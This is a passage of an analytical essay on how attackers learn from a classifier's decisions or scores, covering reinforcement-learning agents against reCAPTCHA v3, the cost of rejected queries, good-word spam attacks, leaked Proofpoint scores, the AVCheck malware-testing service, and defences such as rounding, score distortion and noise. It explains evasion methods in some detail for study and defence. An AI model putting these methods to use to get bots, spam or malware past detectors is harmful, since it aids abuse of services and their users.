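so that *w* = 0 means 50%, and a higher *w* means a higher probability. Reinforce, the algorithm in the 2019 study, works as follows for this choice if the step size is 1. After a visit with reward *R*, it adds *R*(1 − *q*) to *w* if the script chose the long pause, and subtracts *Rq* if it chose the short one.

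The script starts with a 50% probability of choosing a long pause. If it chooses one, it receives a reward of 0.6, and that probability rises to 57%. If it chooses a short pause instead, it receives a reward of 0.05, which makes the short pause slightly more likely and lowers the probability of a long one to 49%. Over many visits, the larger increases outweigh the smaller decreases, and the script settles on the long pause.

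The reward can be a score, or it can be 1 if the website accepts the script and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the probability of the long pause after one visit for four kinds of reward.

| Reward | After a long pause | After a short pause |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 57% | 49% |
| Pass or fail, threshold 0.5 | 62% | 50% |
| Pass or fail, threshold 0.7 | 50% | 50% |
| A score that is always 0.9 | 61% | 39% |

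With a threshold of 0.7, the website rejects both pauses. An agent that receives only rejections never changes its policy, while one that receives the scores still learns that the long pause is better. The two adjustments in the last row are equal and opposite, so they cancel out on average. This remains true as *q* changes, because the pause that the script chooses more often gets a smaller adjustment each time. The script may still drift towards one of the pauses, but by luck rather than because of the reward.

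A real visit consists of many small actions, such as mouse movements, but produces only one score, at the end. The score doesn't show which movements raised or lowered it, so the algorithm has to reinforce or discourage all of them. It can identify the useful movements only over many visits.

### An agent that scored 0.9

Akrout, Feriani and Akrout (2019) reported the best-known result against version 3 in *Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning*. They presented it at the RLDM 2019 conference in Montreal, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2019). They treated the web page as a grid on which an agent moves the mouse one step up, down, left or right at a time until it reaches the reCAPTCHA checkbox or runs out of steps. A run counted as a success if reCAPTCHA gave it a score of 0.9.

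On a grid of 100 × 100 positions, 97.4% of 1,000 runs succeeded. For larger screens, the researchers divided the page into squares of that size and applied the same agent to each in turn, which gave a success rate of 96.7% on a grid of 1,000 × 1,000. The score of 0.9 is far above the threshold of 0.5 that Google suggests as a starting point. With 1,000 runs, chance accounts for only about one percentage point either way, so the success rate is precise enough, but it is much harder to say what it measures.

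reCAPTCHA v3 gives its score only to the website's owner, as Sophos explained when v3 was new, so a normal user receives no feedback. The paper nevertheless says that after each run the agent receives reCAPTCHA's feedback "as would any normal user". To count the runs that scored 0.9, the researchers must have had an owner's view of the scores or a page that displayed them. The 97.4% figure therefore applies to someone practising where the scores are visible, not to an ordinary visitor to someone else's website.

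The checkbox is also puzzling because v3 has none, and the paper itself says that v3 "removed any user interface". The researchers may have put their own button on the page and requested a score when the agent clicked it, but they don't say so.

The paper is ambiguous about whether the agent learned from reCAPTCHA's scores. It describes the score as the reward when explaining the method, but its account of the experiment says that the researchers trained the agent "on a grid world of a specific size" and then applied the finished policy to reCAPTCHA. If the grid world was a simulation that rewarded the agent for reaching its target, the agent learned nothing from Google's scores, and the experiment shows only that the resulting movements passed. *Broken Gates* (2026), a study of how well bot defences hold up against newer AI agents, doesn't resolve the ambiguity. It credits the 2019 agent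 with learning human-like mouse movements, but mentions the v3 score as a reward only when discussing the 2022 study.

The paper also doesn't compare the trained agent with an untrained one, or with a mouse that goes straight to the target. Some evidence suggests that the movements mattered. When the agent moved 10 pixels at a time instead of one, reCAPTCHA classified it as a bot in more than 20% of runs, and Akrout and colleagues suspect that the jumps looked inhuman. But other observations suggest that the browser mattered more. Their first attempts used common software for automating browsers, and the scores were always low, even when a person used that browser. The network connection and a logged-in Google account also affected the score. A good part of the 97.4% may therefore be due to an ordinary-looking browser rather than the mouse movements.

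When the paper attracted press attention, Nan Jiang, who studies captchas at Bournemouth University, said that machine learning could in theory defeat any test that relied purely on behaviour, but that Google also estimates how far it can trust the visitor's browser or device. Once Google trusts the browser or device, "whatever you do will still allow you to pass the test" (Bournemouth University, *Dr Nan Jiang’s research is featured again on WIRED.co.uk*, 2019). If Jiang is right, a high success rate is weak evidence that the mouse movements were humanlike.

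### Does v3 always return 0.9?

CleanTalk's *Recaptcha v3 always returns 0.9 score* raises a different doubt about experiments of this kind. CleanTalk sells a competing spam filter, which the article recommends at the end. The company looked into complaints from users who got the same score whenever they tested v3. For 24 hours, it sent a simple bot from three IP addresses to a test website that allowed no other traffic, and every request scored 0.9.

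CleanTalk says Google gives every visitor 0.9 until its model has seen enough of a website's traffic, to avoid turning away real people. This explanation is a guess, but it fits Google's warning that scores on a test site may differ from those on a live one. The "always" in the title is a large overstatement, because CleanTalk tested one bot on one empty website and itself says that an accurate score requires live traffic. Scores did vary elsewhere, and Akrout and colleagues got 0.3 when they connected through an anonymity network.

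A page that gave everyone 0.9 can't fully explain the 97.4%, because scores in the 2019 study changed with the browser, the connection and the length of the steps. CleanTalk's bot used the same automation software that had always scored low in that study. Either the two websites differed in some way that affected the scores, or Google changed the service between the two tests.

If CleanTalk's guess is right for new websites, an adversary who registers one to practise on may learn nothing from its scores. A score that never varies carries zero bits of information, so an agent trained on it drifts at random, as in the last row of the table. The adversary may be worse off than without any scores, because a long series of 0.9s looks like success. An honest developer who tests a new form with a script gets the same unvarying scores, and may conclude that v3 doesn't work.

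### From their own website to one that hid its scores

The setup in *Captcha me if you can* (Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and colleagues, 2022) was closer to a real adversary's situation. Stanislowski, who reviewed the study for a student seminar in 2025, describes three agents of increasing ability. The simplest, Piecewise, moved the mouse in straight segments. Bezier moved it in curves and could vary its delays. Abstract could do all of this and also type and scroll.

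The table shows how much the researchers could see on each of the three websites:

| Website | Traffic | What the researchers saw | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, their own | Set up for the experiment | Scores | Piecewise trained and tested, Bezier trained |
| B, with the owner's cooperation | Hundreds of requests a day | Scores | Bezier tested, Abstract trained |
| C, without any cooperation | Thousands of requests a day | Whether the website blocked the agent | Abstract tested |

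Training took months of real visits, according to *Broken Gates*. The agents couldn't hurry, because frequent or repetitive requests lower the score by themselves.

On website B, Abstract's average score rose from about 0.45 to about 0.65 as it learned. Bezier, which was no longer learning, did well at first but later did worse. Stanislowski thinks reCAPTCHA probably came to recognise Bezier's repetitive behaviour. If so, Bezier made what it had learned on website A less useful by repeating it, and the fourth premise of the argument for feedback, that the rule stays the same long enough, held only partly.

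The researchers also ran a baseline bot that didn't learn, and its average score on website B stayed above 0.5. Stanislowski finds this alarming because 0.5 is the default threshold, and infers that even a naive bot can get past v3 if its browser looks trustworthy. But a bot can average above the threshold and still fail on many visits. If it scores 0.9 on 55% of its visits and 0.1 on the rest, its average is 0.54, and the website blocks 45% of its visits.

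To get a more direct answer, the researchers grouped the sessions on Website C by how reCAPTCHA was likely to judge a browser that had not yet done anything, and counted how often each bot got through.

| Sessions on website C | Baseline bot | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with high trust | 84.3% | 99.6% |
| Starting with low trust | 20.8% | 70.1% |

(Stanislowski calls this website A at one point, but the heading of the results and the description of the websites both make it C.)

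In low-trust sessions, the website blocked the baseline bot about four times out of five and Abstract about three times out of ten. Learned behaviour made a large difference, but trust made a larger one, since the baseline bot, which had learned nothing, got through more often with high trust than Abstract did with low trust. This would also explain the results of the 2016 mouse tests. If behaviour matters mostly for visitors whom Google doesn't trust yet, an experimenter with a trusted cookie would hardly notice its effect.

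Abstract learned from the scores on website B, and the researchers then tested it on C without further training. The 70.1% therefore shows that behaviour learned on one website still worked on another. The experiment didn't test whether an adversary can learn to beat v3 by watching only what it blocks. The behaviour might have failed on C, because Google's models also learn from each website's own traffic. It probably worked because people and bots differ in much the same ways on both websites.

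An agent could probably have learned from the blocks on C alone, though more slowly. The baseline bot got through 20.8% of the time in low-trust sessions, so each outcome would have provided about 0.74 bits of information at the start, and passing one time in five would have given the agent some rewards to learn from. But it would have needed a great many failures, each a blocked visit to someone else's website. The researchers avoided nearly all of these blocked visits by training the agent on B.

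Stanislowski mentions later research by Maxime Sateur and others that used a similar approach against Turnstile, a rival service from Cloudflare that tells websites only whether a visitor passed or failed. He takes this as a sign that withholding the score from site owners isn't enough protection either. This may be because an agent can learn human-like behaviour from one service's scores and then use it on a service that doesn't give any.

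The researchers reported their findings to Google, which closed the report as "intended behavior/won't fix". Stanislowski supposes that Google expects v3 to adapt to such bots by itself. A simpler explanation may be that Google couldn't fix the problem without taking away the scores that site owners use v3 to get. The agents of 2022 learned from those scores, which Google sends to every site owner on purpose. In 2016, by contrast, Google had received a list of specific weaknesses, such as its trust in old cookies, that it could correct one by one.

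### Old percentages and the current service

Bots' success rates against reCAPTCHA today could be higher or lower than in these experiments. Google changed version 2 in response to the 2016 study, version 3 keeps learning from new traffic, and the bots have changed as well.

Even at the time, the rates were specific to particular websites. Both bots would probably have got through less often if the owner of website C had chosen a stricter threshold. Stanislowski also doesn't report how often people got through on website C. Abstract's 70.1% would be nearly as good as the human rate if the site blocked one in four people who arrived with an unfamiliar browser, but if it blocked almost nobody, the agent would still be fairly easy to tell from a person.

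reCAPTCHA's reliance on trust may have lasted longer than any of the percentages. *Broken Gates* reports tests from 2026 in which the v3 score depended on whether the browser had a persistent identity, and a bot needed no training in human behaviour. Months of practice with the mouse would then be largely unnecessary, but the finding comes from a single workflow, and other websites may differ.

Google could answer these questions from its own records, which cover millions of websites. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) asked for access to large-scale data for *Dazed & Confused*, their study of how people cope with version 2, but Google's legal team refused. They ran the study instead on the account pages of the School of Information & Computer Sciences at the University of California, Irvine.

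## What probing costs, and how it is done in practice

On a website that guards something, a rejected query usually does the adversary more harm than an accepted one, although most studies of attacks count the two equally. When the website with the two-feature detector rejects the script, it may also close the account, block the internet address or refuse the payment card from then on. An accepted registration has none of these consequences and gives the script's author a working account.

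Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr put this difference into a formula in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*:

cost = *Q* · *c*₀ + *Q*ᵣ · *c*ᵣ

Here *Q* is the total number of queries, *c*₀ the base cost of a query, *Q*ᵣ the number of rejected queries, and *c*ᵣ the additional cost of a rejection. A rejection adds *c*ᵣ even when the classifier is wrong, such as when a social media filter mistakes a photo of a puppy for pornography.

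To estimate how much a rejected query harms an attacker, Debenedetti and colleagues looked at rules that Facebook and Twitter had published by 2023. Facebook let people upload up to 1,000 photos to an album, but stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts for "repeated violations". From this, Debenedetti and colleagues guess that a rejected query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as harmful to the attacker as an ordinary one. The guess is rough because neither company says much about its filters, and the ratio is quite different for other services. An online shop, for example, charges for the orders it accepts, so accepted queries also cost the attacker money.

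### The same search at different prices

The script's author used ten queries to search for the shortest pause that works, halving the range each time, and the website rejected six of them. Suppose each registration costs $0.01, and each rejection costs another $2 to replace an account and an address. (These prices are invented, as is the detector.) The search then costs 10 × $0.01 + 6 × $2 = $12.10.

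The author already knew that a pause of 1,000 milliseconds works, and could shorten it by 1 millisecond at a time until the website rejects the script at 699. This takes 301 queries, but only the last is rejected, so it costs $5.01. A compromise is to shorten the pause by 32 milliseconds at a time until the first rejection, then return to the last pause that worked and shorten it by 1 millisecond at a time. This takes 23 queries, two of which are rejected, and costs $4.23.

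| Search | Queries | Rejections | Cost if a rejection adds $0 | $2 | $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | 6 | $0.10 | $12.10 | $30.10 |
| Shortening in steps of 32, then 1 | 23 | 2 | $0.23 | $4.23 | $10.23 |
| Shortening in steps of 1 | 301 | 1 | $3.01 | $5.01 | $8.01 |
| Lengthening from 1 in steps of 1 | 700 | 699 | $7.00 | $1,405.00 | $3,502.00 |

Halving needs the fewest queries, but it is the cheapest search only if each rejection adds no more than about 3 cents to the cost. The slowest search in the table is also very expensive, because it approaches the threshold from the side where queries are rejected. An author who doesn't care about a few milliseconds can stop the compromise search at its first rejection, having spent $2.10 to find a working pause of 712 milliseconds.

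The eggs in the paper's title come from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which someone can drop an egg without breaking it. A broken egg corresponds to a rejection. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, but someone with two can take large steps until the first egg breaks and small ones after that.

The puzzle also changes the measure of information from bits per query to bits per rejection. Halving yields up to one bit per query, the most possible, but about half of its queries are rejected, so it yields about two bits per rejection. The search in steps of 1 millisecond yields all ten bits for a single rejection.

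### Image attacks with fewer rejections

Attacks that use only decisions to follow a boundary do badly by this measure, because they send their queries where acceptance and rejection are about equally likely. Debenedetti and colleagues counted the rejections on ImageNet photographs, treating a query as rejected if a ResNet-50 still gave the picture its original label. The table shows how many queries each attack needed to bring the typical change below a set limit. The limit applies to the straight-line distance from the original picture in the first three rows, and to the largest change in any colour value in the last two.

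| Attack | Queries | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Cheng and colleagues | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump, largest change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS, largest change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

In these attacks, the adversary uses some queries to measure how far away the boundary is in a given direction, and others to check which side of the boundary a nearby point is on. It can measure a distance with a single rejection by approaching the boundary from the accepted side, as in the search for the shortest pause. It can't limit rejections this way when checking nearby points, because it only learns which ones the classifier rejects by submitting them.

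The redesign therefore revived the method of Cheng and colleagues, which later attacks had abandoned because it measures a distance for every small change in direction. With the new measurements, its rejections fell from 4,975 to 686, fewer than HopSkipJump needed. Debenedetti and colleagues then used the same measurements in HopSkipJump, which reduced its rejections by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, depending on the task. They also prove that, under certain conditions, estimating directions in this way should reduce rejections by a factor that grows with the square of the number of features. A photograph has about 150,000 features, so the measured reduction is small compared with the theoretical one.

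The saving also required many more accepted queries, so the new version of HopSkipJump needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total as the original. By the paper's figures for ImageNet, it would be cheaper than the original only if one rejection cost as much as roughly 3,300 ordinary queries. That ratio is within the range estimated for Facebook and Twitter, but the adversary would have to send more than a million variations of one picture without anyone noticing. The researchers consider the attack probably impractical.

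RayS was easier to improve. It tries raising some colour values and lowering others by the same amount, and keeps a new combination if that brings the boundary closer. It doesn't need to measure exactly how much closer, so the redesigned version can often stop measuring before it gets a rejection. It needed 103 to 181 rejections, less than half as many as the original, but two to three and a half times as many accepted queries. A variant with two step sizes reduced rejections by a factor of 1.77 and accepted queries by 8%, so it is better than the original RayS however the two are weighted.

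Debenedetti and colleagues then tried both versions of RayS on a commercial service that detects pornographic images, using 200 pictures. To get the typical change down to 32 of 255 levels per colour value, the original needed 225 queries with 172 rejections, and the redesigned version needed 311 queries with 79 rejections. People could see the changes but could still tell what the pictures showed. The service charged the same for every answer, so the researchers used Facebook's rules to work out how many accounts an adversary would lose to rejections. If an adversary abandons each account after seven violations, the original attack uses 25 accounts and the redesigned one uses 12. An adversary willing to wait out the one-day restrictions would need fewer.

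The commercial service was harder to fool than the laboratory networks, probably because of rounding. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many attacks rely on much smaller steps. An attacker using one of these methods on a real service often can't tell whether a small change in direction brought the image closer to the boundary.

An adversary who sees scores still pays these costs. Score-based attacks usually start from a rejected input, so the classifier rejects nearly every query until the attack reaches the boundary. In the two-feature example, the adversary needed three rejected queries to find the best direction, which would cost $6.03 at the invented prices. On a real network, score-based attacks can take hundreds or thousands of queries, and Debenedetti and colleagues call the existing ones "blatantly non-stealthy".

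### A spam filter with and without feedback

Spammers lose little when a filter rejects a message. They don't need an account with the recipient, and a blocked message costs as little to send as a delivered one. The difficulty is finding out which messages the filter blocked.

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalls two tests he presented at a 2004 MIT conference. He ran them on POPFile, a filter that learns how often each word occurs in one person's spam and legitimate mail. Its defenders thought this made it hard to fool. The programmer Paul Graham had argued in 2002 that spammers would need the words especially common in the recipient's own mail, such as friends' names, and had no way to learn them.

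In the test without feedback, Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, and the filter let through only 0.04% of the altered messages. In the test with feedback, each message also contained a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone's mail program loads it. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second filter on the random words it had contained. After 10,000 messages to one recipient, he had a small set of words that could get spam past the filter, which was information Graham had thought spammers could not get.

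If the messages in the second test also got through at a rate of 0.04%, each outcome gave about 0.005 bits of information on average, or about 50 bits across all 10,000. This was enough to find words that worked for one recipient, but those words won't necessarily work for others. A spammer who repeated the test for a million addresses would have to send ten billion messages. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical and pointed out that a mail program can stop it by not loading remote images.

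An attacker could also guess the words without sending test messages. In *spam classification breaker*, a message to a mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported looking up uncommon words on web pages near his own email address. About 40% of them occurred only in his legitimate mail. This worked less well than the web bugs, but he thought it practical.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how much a spammer gains from feedback. They counted how many words a spammer has to add to get half of the blocked spam past each of two filters trained on Hotmail messages. One, naive Bayes, weighs each word separately. The other, maximum entropy, adjusts all the weights together.

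| How the spammer chooses the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public texts, without queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| Any helpful words found with queries | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| The most helpful words found with queries | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

Feedback helped the simulated spammer more against the maximum-entropy filter, although that filter missed 31% less spam in ordinary use. The filter gave a few words very large weights, so once the spammer had found those words, a handful of them was enough to get a message through.

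Whether 60,000 queries are worth sending depends on what the spammer does with the result. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million emails past a filter, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Judging a query count therefore also requires considering how many times the adversary can reuse what they learned.

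### Practising on a substitute

With a substitute model, an adversary can do most of the searching offline and send the real service only inputs that get past the substitute. Inputs the substitute rejects add no query costs and don't appear in the operator's log.

How many rejections an adversary avoids by using a substitute depends on where the substitute's training examples come from. If the adversary labels them by sending them to the real service, the service must reject some of them, or the substitute can't learn where the boundary is. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that these rejections count against the adversary as in any other attack, but they leave open how many would be needed. Examples from elsewhere avoid these rejections, but a substitute trained on them may be less accurate.

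Suppose the shortest pause that the website's two-feature detector accepts is 700 milliseconds, but the adversary's substitute for the detector accepts 620. The adversary can find the 620-millisecond threshold offline, to the millisecond, but the website will reject a script that uses it. If they add a margin of 100 milliseconds, the website will accept the script. An error in the substitute therefore does the most harm to an adversary who wants the smallest possible change, and may hardly affect one who can add a margin.

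The spam experiment gives an idea of how much an adversary loses by using a substitute instead of querying the filter. Lowd and Meek made word lists without queries by comparing how often each word occurs in public English texts and in an archive of spam. These lists are in effect a crude substitute for the filter, because a naive Bayes filter calculates its weights in much the same way. The simulated spammer needed about four times as many extra words with these lists as with the best list found by querying against naive Bayes, and about 17 times as many against maximum entropy.

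Those figures also assume the right choice of text. With a list based on Reuters news articles, a spammer needed only 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. With a list based on old internet discussions, the spammer needed 257 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. A spammer who never queries the real filter can't tell which list to use, but even a few test messages would help them choose.

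### Scores in returned email

Proofpoint sells a filter that checks email before it reaches a customer's mail server. In 2019, the filter wrote its spam scores into each message's header, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's catalogue of security flaws, describes how outsiders could collect these scores, train a "copy-cat" model on them, and use it to write emails that scored better. According to AVID (2023), a database of flaws in AI systems, researchers who presented the work at a security conference in 2019 built such a model and then used what they learned from it to get past the live system.

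The header was meant for Proofpoint's customers, but it could also reach the sender. If an email was sent to a nonexistent address, the customer's mail server might return it with the score still in the header. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) recommends that customers set the filter to reject such messages before they reach the mail server. Customers can also remove the scores from the header, which Proofpoint says doesn't make the filter less effective.

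Proofpoint rated the flaw low severity, 3.7 out of 10. It objected that the copied score was only an interim result, which the product doesn't use directly to block spam, and that it updates its spam rules every five minutes. Most of its customers also used a newer scoring system that adapts to each recipient. These are reasonable objections to the claim that anyone copied the whole product, but an interim score can still help a spammer if it tends to rise and fall with the final verdict. Frequent updates protect the filter only if they change the rules enough to make the copy misleading. Proofpoint doesn't say how much they change, and neither public database gives a success rate, so it's hard to tell how much the copy would have helped a real spammer.

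### Testing malware before releasing it

Malware authors don't always need a substitute. Antivirus programs run on customers' computers, so anyone can obtain the real product and see whether it raises an alarm. Some services test malware for criminals against many antivirus products at once.

One of them, AVCheck, let its users test malicious programs against several antivirus engines before releasing them, "without raising alarms", according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported in *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated* that the Dutch police considered it one of the most widely used services of its kind in the world.

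The US Department of Justice, working with the Dutch and Finnish authorities, seized AVCheck's domain and three others on 27 May 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). The other domains belonged to "crypting" services, which alter malware so that antivirus programs are less likely to recognise it. According to Tech Monitor, criminals disguised a program with a crypting service, tested it on a site such as AVCheck, and released it only once no antivirus product detected it. Before the seizure, investigators had put a fake login page on AVCheck to warn its users that they were risking prosecution.

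In the cost formula, a testing service reduces the cost of a rejection to almost that of any other query. When an antivirus product catches malware on a victim's computer, the victim is warned and the manufacturer may get a copy, whereas after a private test the malware's author only has to alter it and try again. Unlike a substitute, the tested product is the one the author will face later, although an update in the meantime can make the result out of date. A website's operator has an advantage over an antivirus manufacturer, because the adversary can't install the website's detector at home and has to query it where the operator can see.

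### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*"Real attackers don't compute gradients"* is the title of a 2022 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues. If the title is right, much of the research on following decision boundaries describes attacks that hardly anyone carries out.

The documented cases give this view considerable support. Graham-Cumming inserted random words into messages and kept the words from those that got through. Malware authors alter a program and test it again. People who tried to fool ID.me's face recognition in 2020 wore masks. Even researchers who design elaborate attacks have rarely tried them on a system that guards something. Debenedetti and colleagues note that earlier attacks on malware detectors and copyright filters either assumed full knowledge of the model or used a substitute. Tests that relied only on a live service's decisions used services like Clarifai,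 which weren't guarding anything, and some covered only three to five pictures because every query cost money.

Sethi and Kantardzic have a similar reservation about a method that makes many variants of a malicious file, keeps the most successful and varies those again. They find it attractive because it works for almost any kind of input, but it needs many queries and a measure of partial success, which a classifier that only accepts or rejects doesn't provide.

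However, computing gradients is only one way to choose the next input, and attackers can learn from the last decision without any mathematics. A malware author who sees that one product still detects a program, changes the program and tests it again is using decisions as feedback, as HopSkipJump does, but less efficiently. When a test costs almost nothing, the inefficiency hardly matters. More efficient methods would help more against a service that punishes every rejection, but even the redesigned RayS would have used up about a dozen accounts to disguise a single picture.

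These cases don't show how common either kind of probing is. Researchers, who publish their work, carried out the spam and Proofpoint attacks, while criminals have good reasons not to publish theirs. AVCheck is the clearest evidence about criminals, and its users wanted the feedback that a yes-or-no decision provides.

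## Answers that reveal less, and who pays for them

An operator who acts on a classifier's decisions can't prevent them from having effects, but can make those effects harder to interpret. The argument that decisions give feedback depends on four premises: the decision changes what happens to the input, the adversary can usually tell what happened, the adversary can choose inputs and try again, and the rule stays the same for long enough. Operators deploy a classifier so that its decisions change what happens to inputs, so they keep the first premise and try to weaken the others or limit the extra information in a score. This also hides information from honest people who use the same service.

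### Withheld and rounded scores

All four premises still hold when the score is withheld, because they are about the decision. The adversary loses only what the score adds, such as signs of progress while every attempt still fails.

Two sets of experiments give a rough idea of how much withholding the scores hinders an attack. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) ran Square Attack, which changes random square patches of a picture and keeps each change that reduces the correct label's lead in the scores. Within 1,000 queries, it fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 99.5% of ImageNet photographs, and its successes took 134 queries on average. With the same limit on how much the picture could change, the decision-only attack of Wang and colleagues needed an average of 198 to 686 queries, depending on the network. The comparison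 is loose because the networks and query limits differ, but a good attack still seems to work without the scores, using a few times as many queries.

Withholding the score on a registration form doesn't hurt honest visitors, who have no use for it. But customers who pay for scores need them. For example, a website owner who received only "accept" or "reject" from reCAPTCHA couldn't choose a threshold. Rounding the scores is a compromise for such services, and it also leaves the four premises unchanged.

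Rounding scores to Google's four levels (0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9) hides small improvements, but an adversary can respond by making larger changes. On the website with the two-feature detector, lengthening the crude script's pause from 50 to 250 milliseconds would raise the level from 0.1 to 0.3.

The four score levels also give the adversary three boundaries to find, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Methods for following a decision boundary work just as well on the 0.2 boundary, so the adversary no longer needs an accepted input to start from.

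Longer steps are less reliable on a real network because its scores don't rise in straight lines. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) made the steps of two score-based attacks five times as long, and the failure rates on ImageNet rose from about 5% to 23% for one attack and 26% for the other. They didn't test rounding, but rounding also forces the adversary to take longer steps. The figures suggest that rounding would stop some attacks and leave most working.

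### Scores that point the wrong way

A service can also distort its scores without changing any decision. A defence called AAA, short for "adversarial attack on attackers", reverses the order of the scores within narrow bands. With bands 0.1 wide, the two-feature website would report a true score of 0.32 as 0.38, and 0.38 as 0.32. An adversary who improved the script would see the reported score fall and undo the improvement. Scores in different bands keep their order and no score crosses the threshold of 0.5, so an honest customer loses little.

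An adversary who knows about the trick can follow the scores in reverse. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested this strategy against two versions of AAA and a defence of their own, which cuts each band into thin slices and reverses the order in only some of them, so that neither following the scores nor reversing them works for long. The table shows the share of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a network still classified correctly after Square Attack had used up to 2,500 queries on each.

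| Defence | Ordinary attack | Attack that reverses direction when stuck | Attack that sometimes accepts a worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| AAA, first version | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| AAA, wavy version | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues take the lowest figure in each row as the defence's real strength, which puts their Dashed Line Defense well ahead. But the attack that did best against it is weak. With no defence at all, it left 58.1% of the pictures correctly classified, whereas the ordinary attack left 1.6%. The 60.9% may therefore reflect the attack's weakness more than the defence's strength, and an attack designed specifically for Dashed Line Defense might do better.

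Javeri and colleagues go further by calculating a separate distortion for each query, so that the direction in which the scores seem to improve differs as much as possible from the true one. On CIFAR-10, this reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% within 1,000 queries, without changing any decision. The defence adds about 15% to the network's response time and makes the scores much less accurate. On ImageNet, the average distortion was equivalent in size to moving 29 percentage points of probability from one label to another. A customer who used the scores to choose which pictures a person should check would often choose the wrong ones.

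Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has no effect on attacks that use only decisions, because it doesn't change any decisions. The same is true of every defence that alters only the scores. At best, such a defence forces an adversary to rely on decisions alone, and according to the figures above, that adversary may still need only a few hundred queries.

### Fresh noise

A website can add random noise to its decisions as well as its scores. If it adds a little noise to each input before classifying it, it applies a slightly different rule to each query, which undermines the premise that the rule is fixed. However, the average of these rules is fixed, and an adversary can find it by repeating queries.

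Suppose the two-feature website adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score it reports. If the script's author lengthens the pause by 50 milliseconds, the true score rises by 0.05, but the reported score falls about 36% of the time. Sending each version 25 times and comparing the averages reduces the error rate to about 4%, but takes 50 queries instead of two. Lengthening the pause by 250 milliseconds gives the same error rate with only two queries.

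This is why researchers disagreed about how well noise protects a classifier. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that a small amount neutralises most query attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin and colleagues replied that earlier work had overestimated the protection from small noise by overlooking the length of the attacker's steps. The protection depends on the size of the noise relative to those steps, and when the noise was no larger than the steps, one standard attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded on almost every picture.

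They also tested attackers who repeat each query and average the answers. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures on which four score-based attacks failed, with a limit of 10,000 queries per picture.

| Attack | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 53.2% | 45.6% | 43.1% |
| Bandit | 60.4% | 52.3% | 49.0% |
| NES | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |

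Averaging undid about half of the protection against Square Attack, but it made NES slightly less effective because the repeats used up queries that the attack needed for more steps. When the researchers raised the query limit in proportion to the repeats, NES's failure rate fell too, from 76.2% to 69.1%.

Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect. Their upper limit on the error left in the attack stays above zero however often the attacker repeats a query. But an upper limit doesn't show that any error has to remain, and Fu and colleagues object that the analysis needed a lower limit. Some error is plausible, because the average describes how the network treats noisy versions of the picture, which differs slightly from how it treats the original. However, the attacker has to fool the noisy network. In another test, on a ResNet-50, the researchers tuned both the steps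 and the number of repeats in the attacker's favour, and the noise stopped Square Attack on only 10.1% of the pictures.

*PopSkipJump* (2021) reports that reversing one answer in 20 at random was enough to make the leading decision-only attacks fail. These attacks rely on every answer being true, so one false answer near the boundary can send them in the wrong direction. The paper then adapts HopSkipJump to tolerate false answers, and the new version did as well against randomised defences as the leading attacks did against undefended networks. The first result therefore shows how fragile the old attacks were, but is little evidence of how much protection noise offers.

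Adding noise makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 96.6% to 93.6%, which nearly doubled the number of mistakes. A website that reversed one decision in ten would turn away a tenth of the people it should admit, and an adversary who used the same crude script for 22 registration attempts would have a 90% chance of getting at least one account. An operator can reduce the damage by adding noise only near the threshold, where the classifier is unsure anyway and where adversaries who follow the boundary send most of their queries.

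### Late reactions

Delaying the response to a detection slows adversaries down, because they wait longer to learn the result of each attempt. Publishers of online games, for example, often record which players use cheating software and ban them together in a wave, days or weeks later. They usually say that an immediate ban would show the software's developers which version or feature had given it away, whereas a wave leaves them with many possible explanations. To measure this benefit, a publisher would have to ban the users of some cheats immediately and those of others later, and compare how quickly the developers adapted. The number of accounts banned in a wave, which publishers like to announce, doesn't measure it. The delay harms honest players, who keep losing to cheaters the publisher has already identified.

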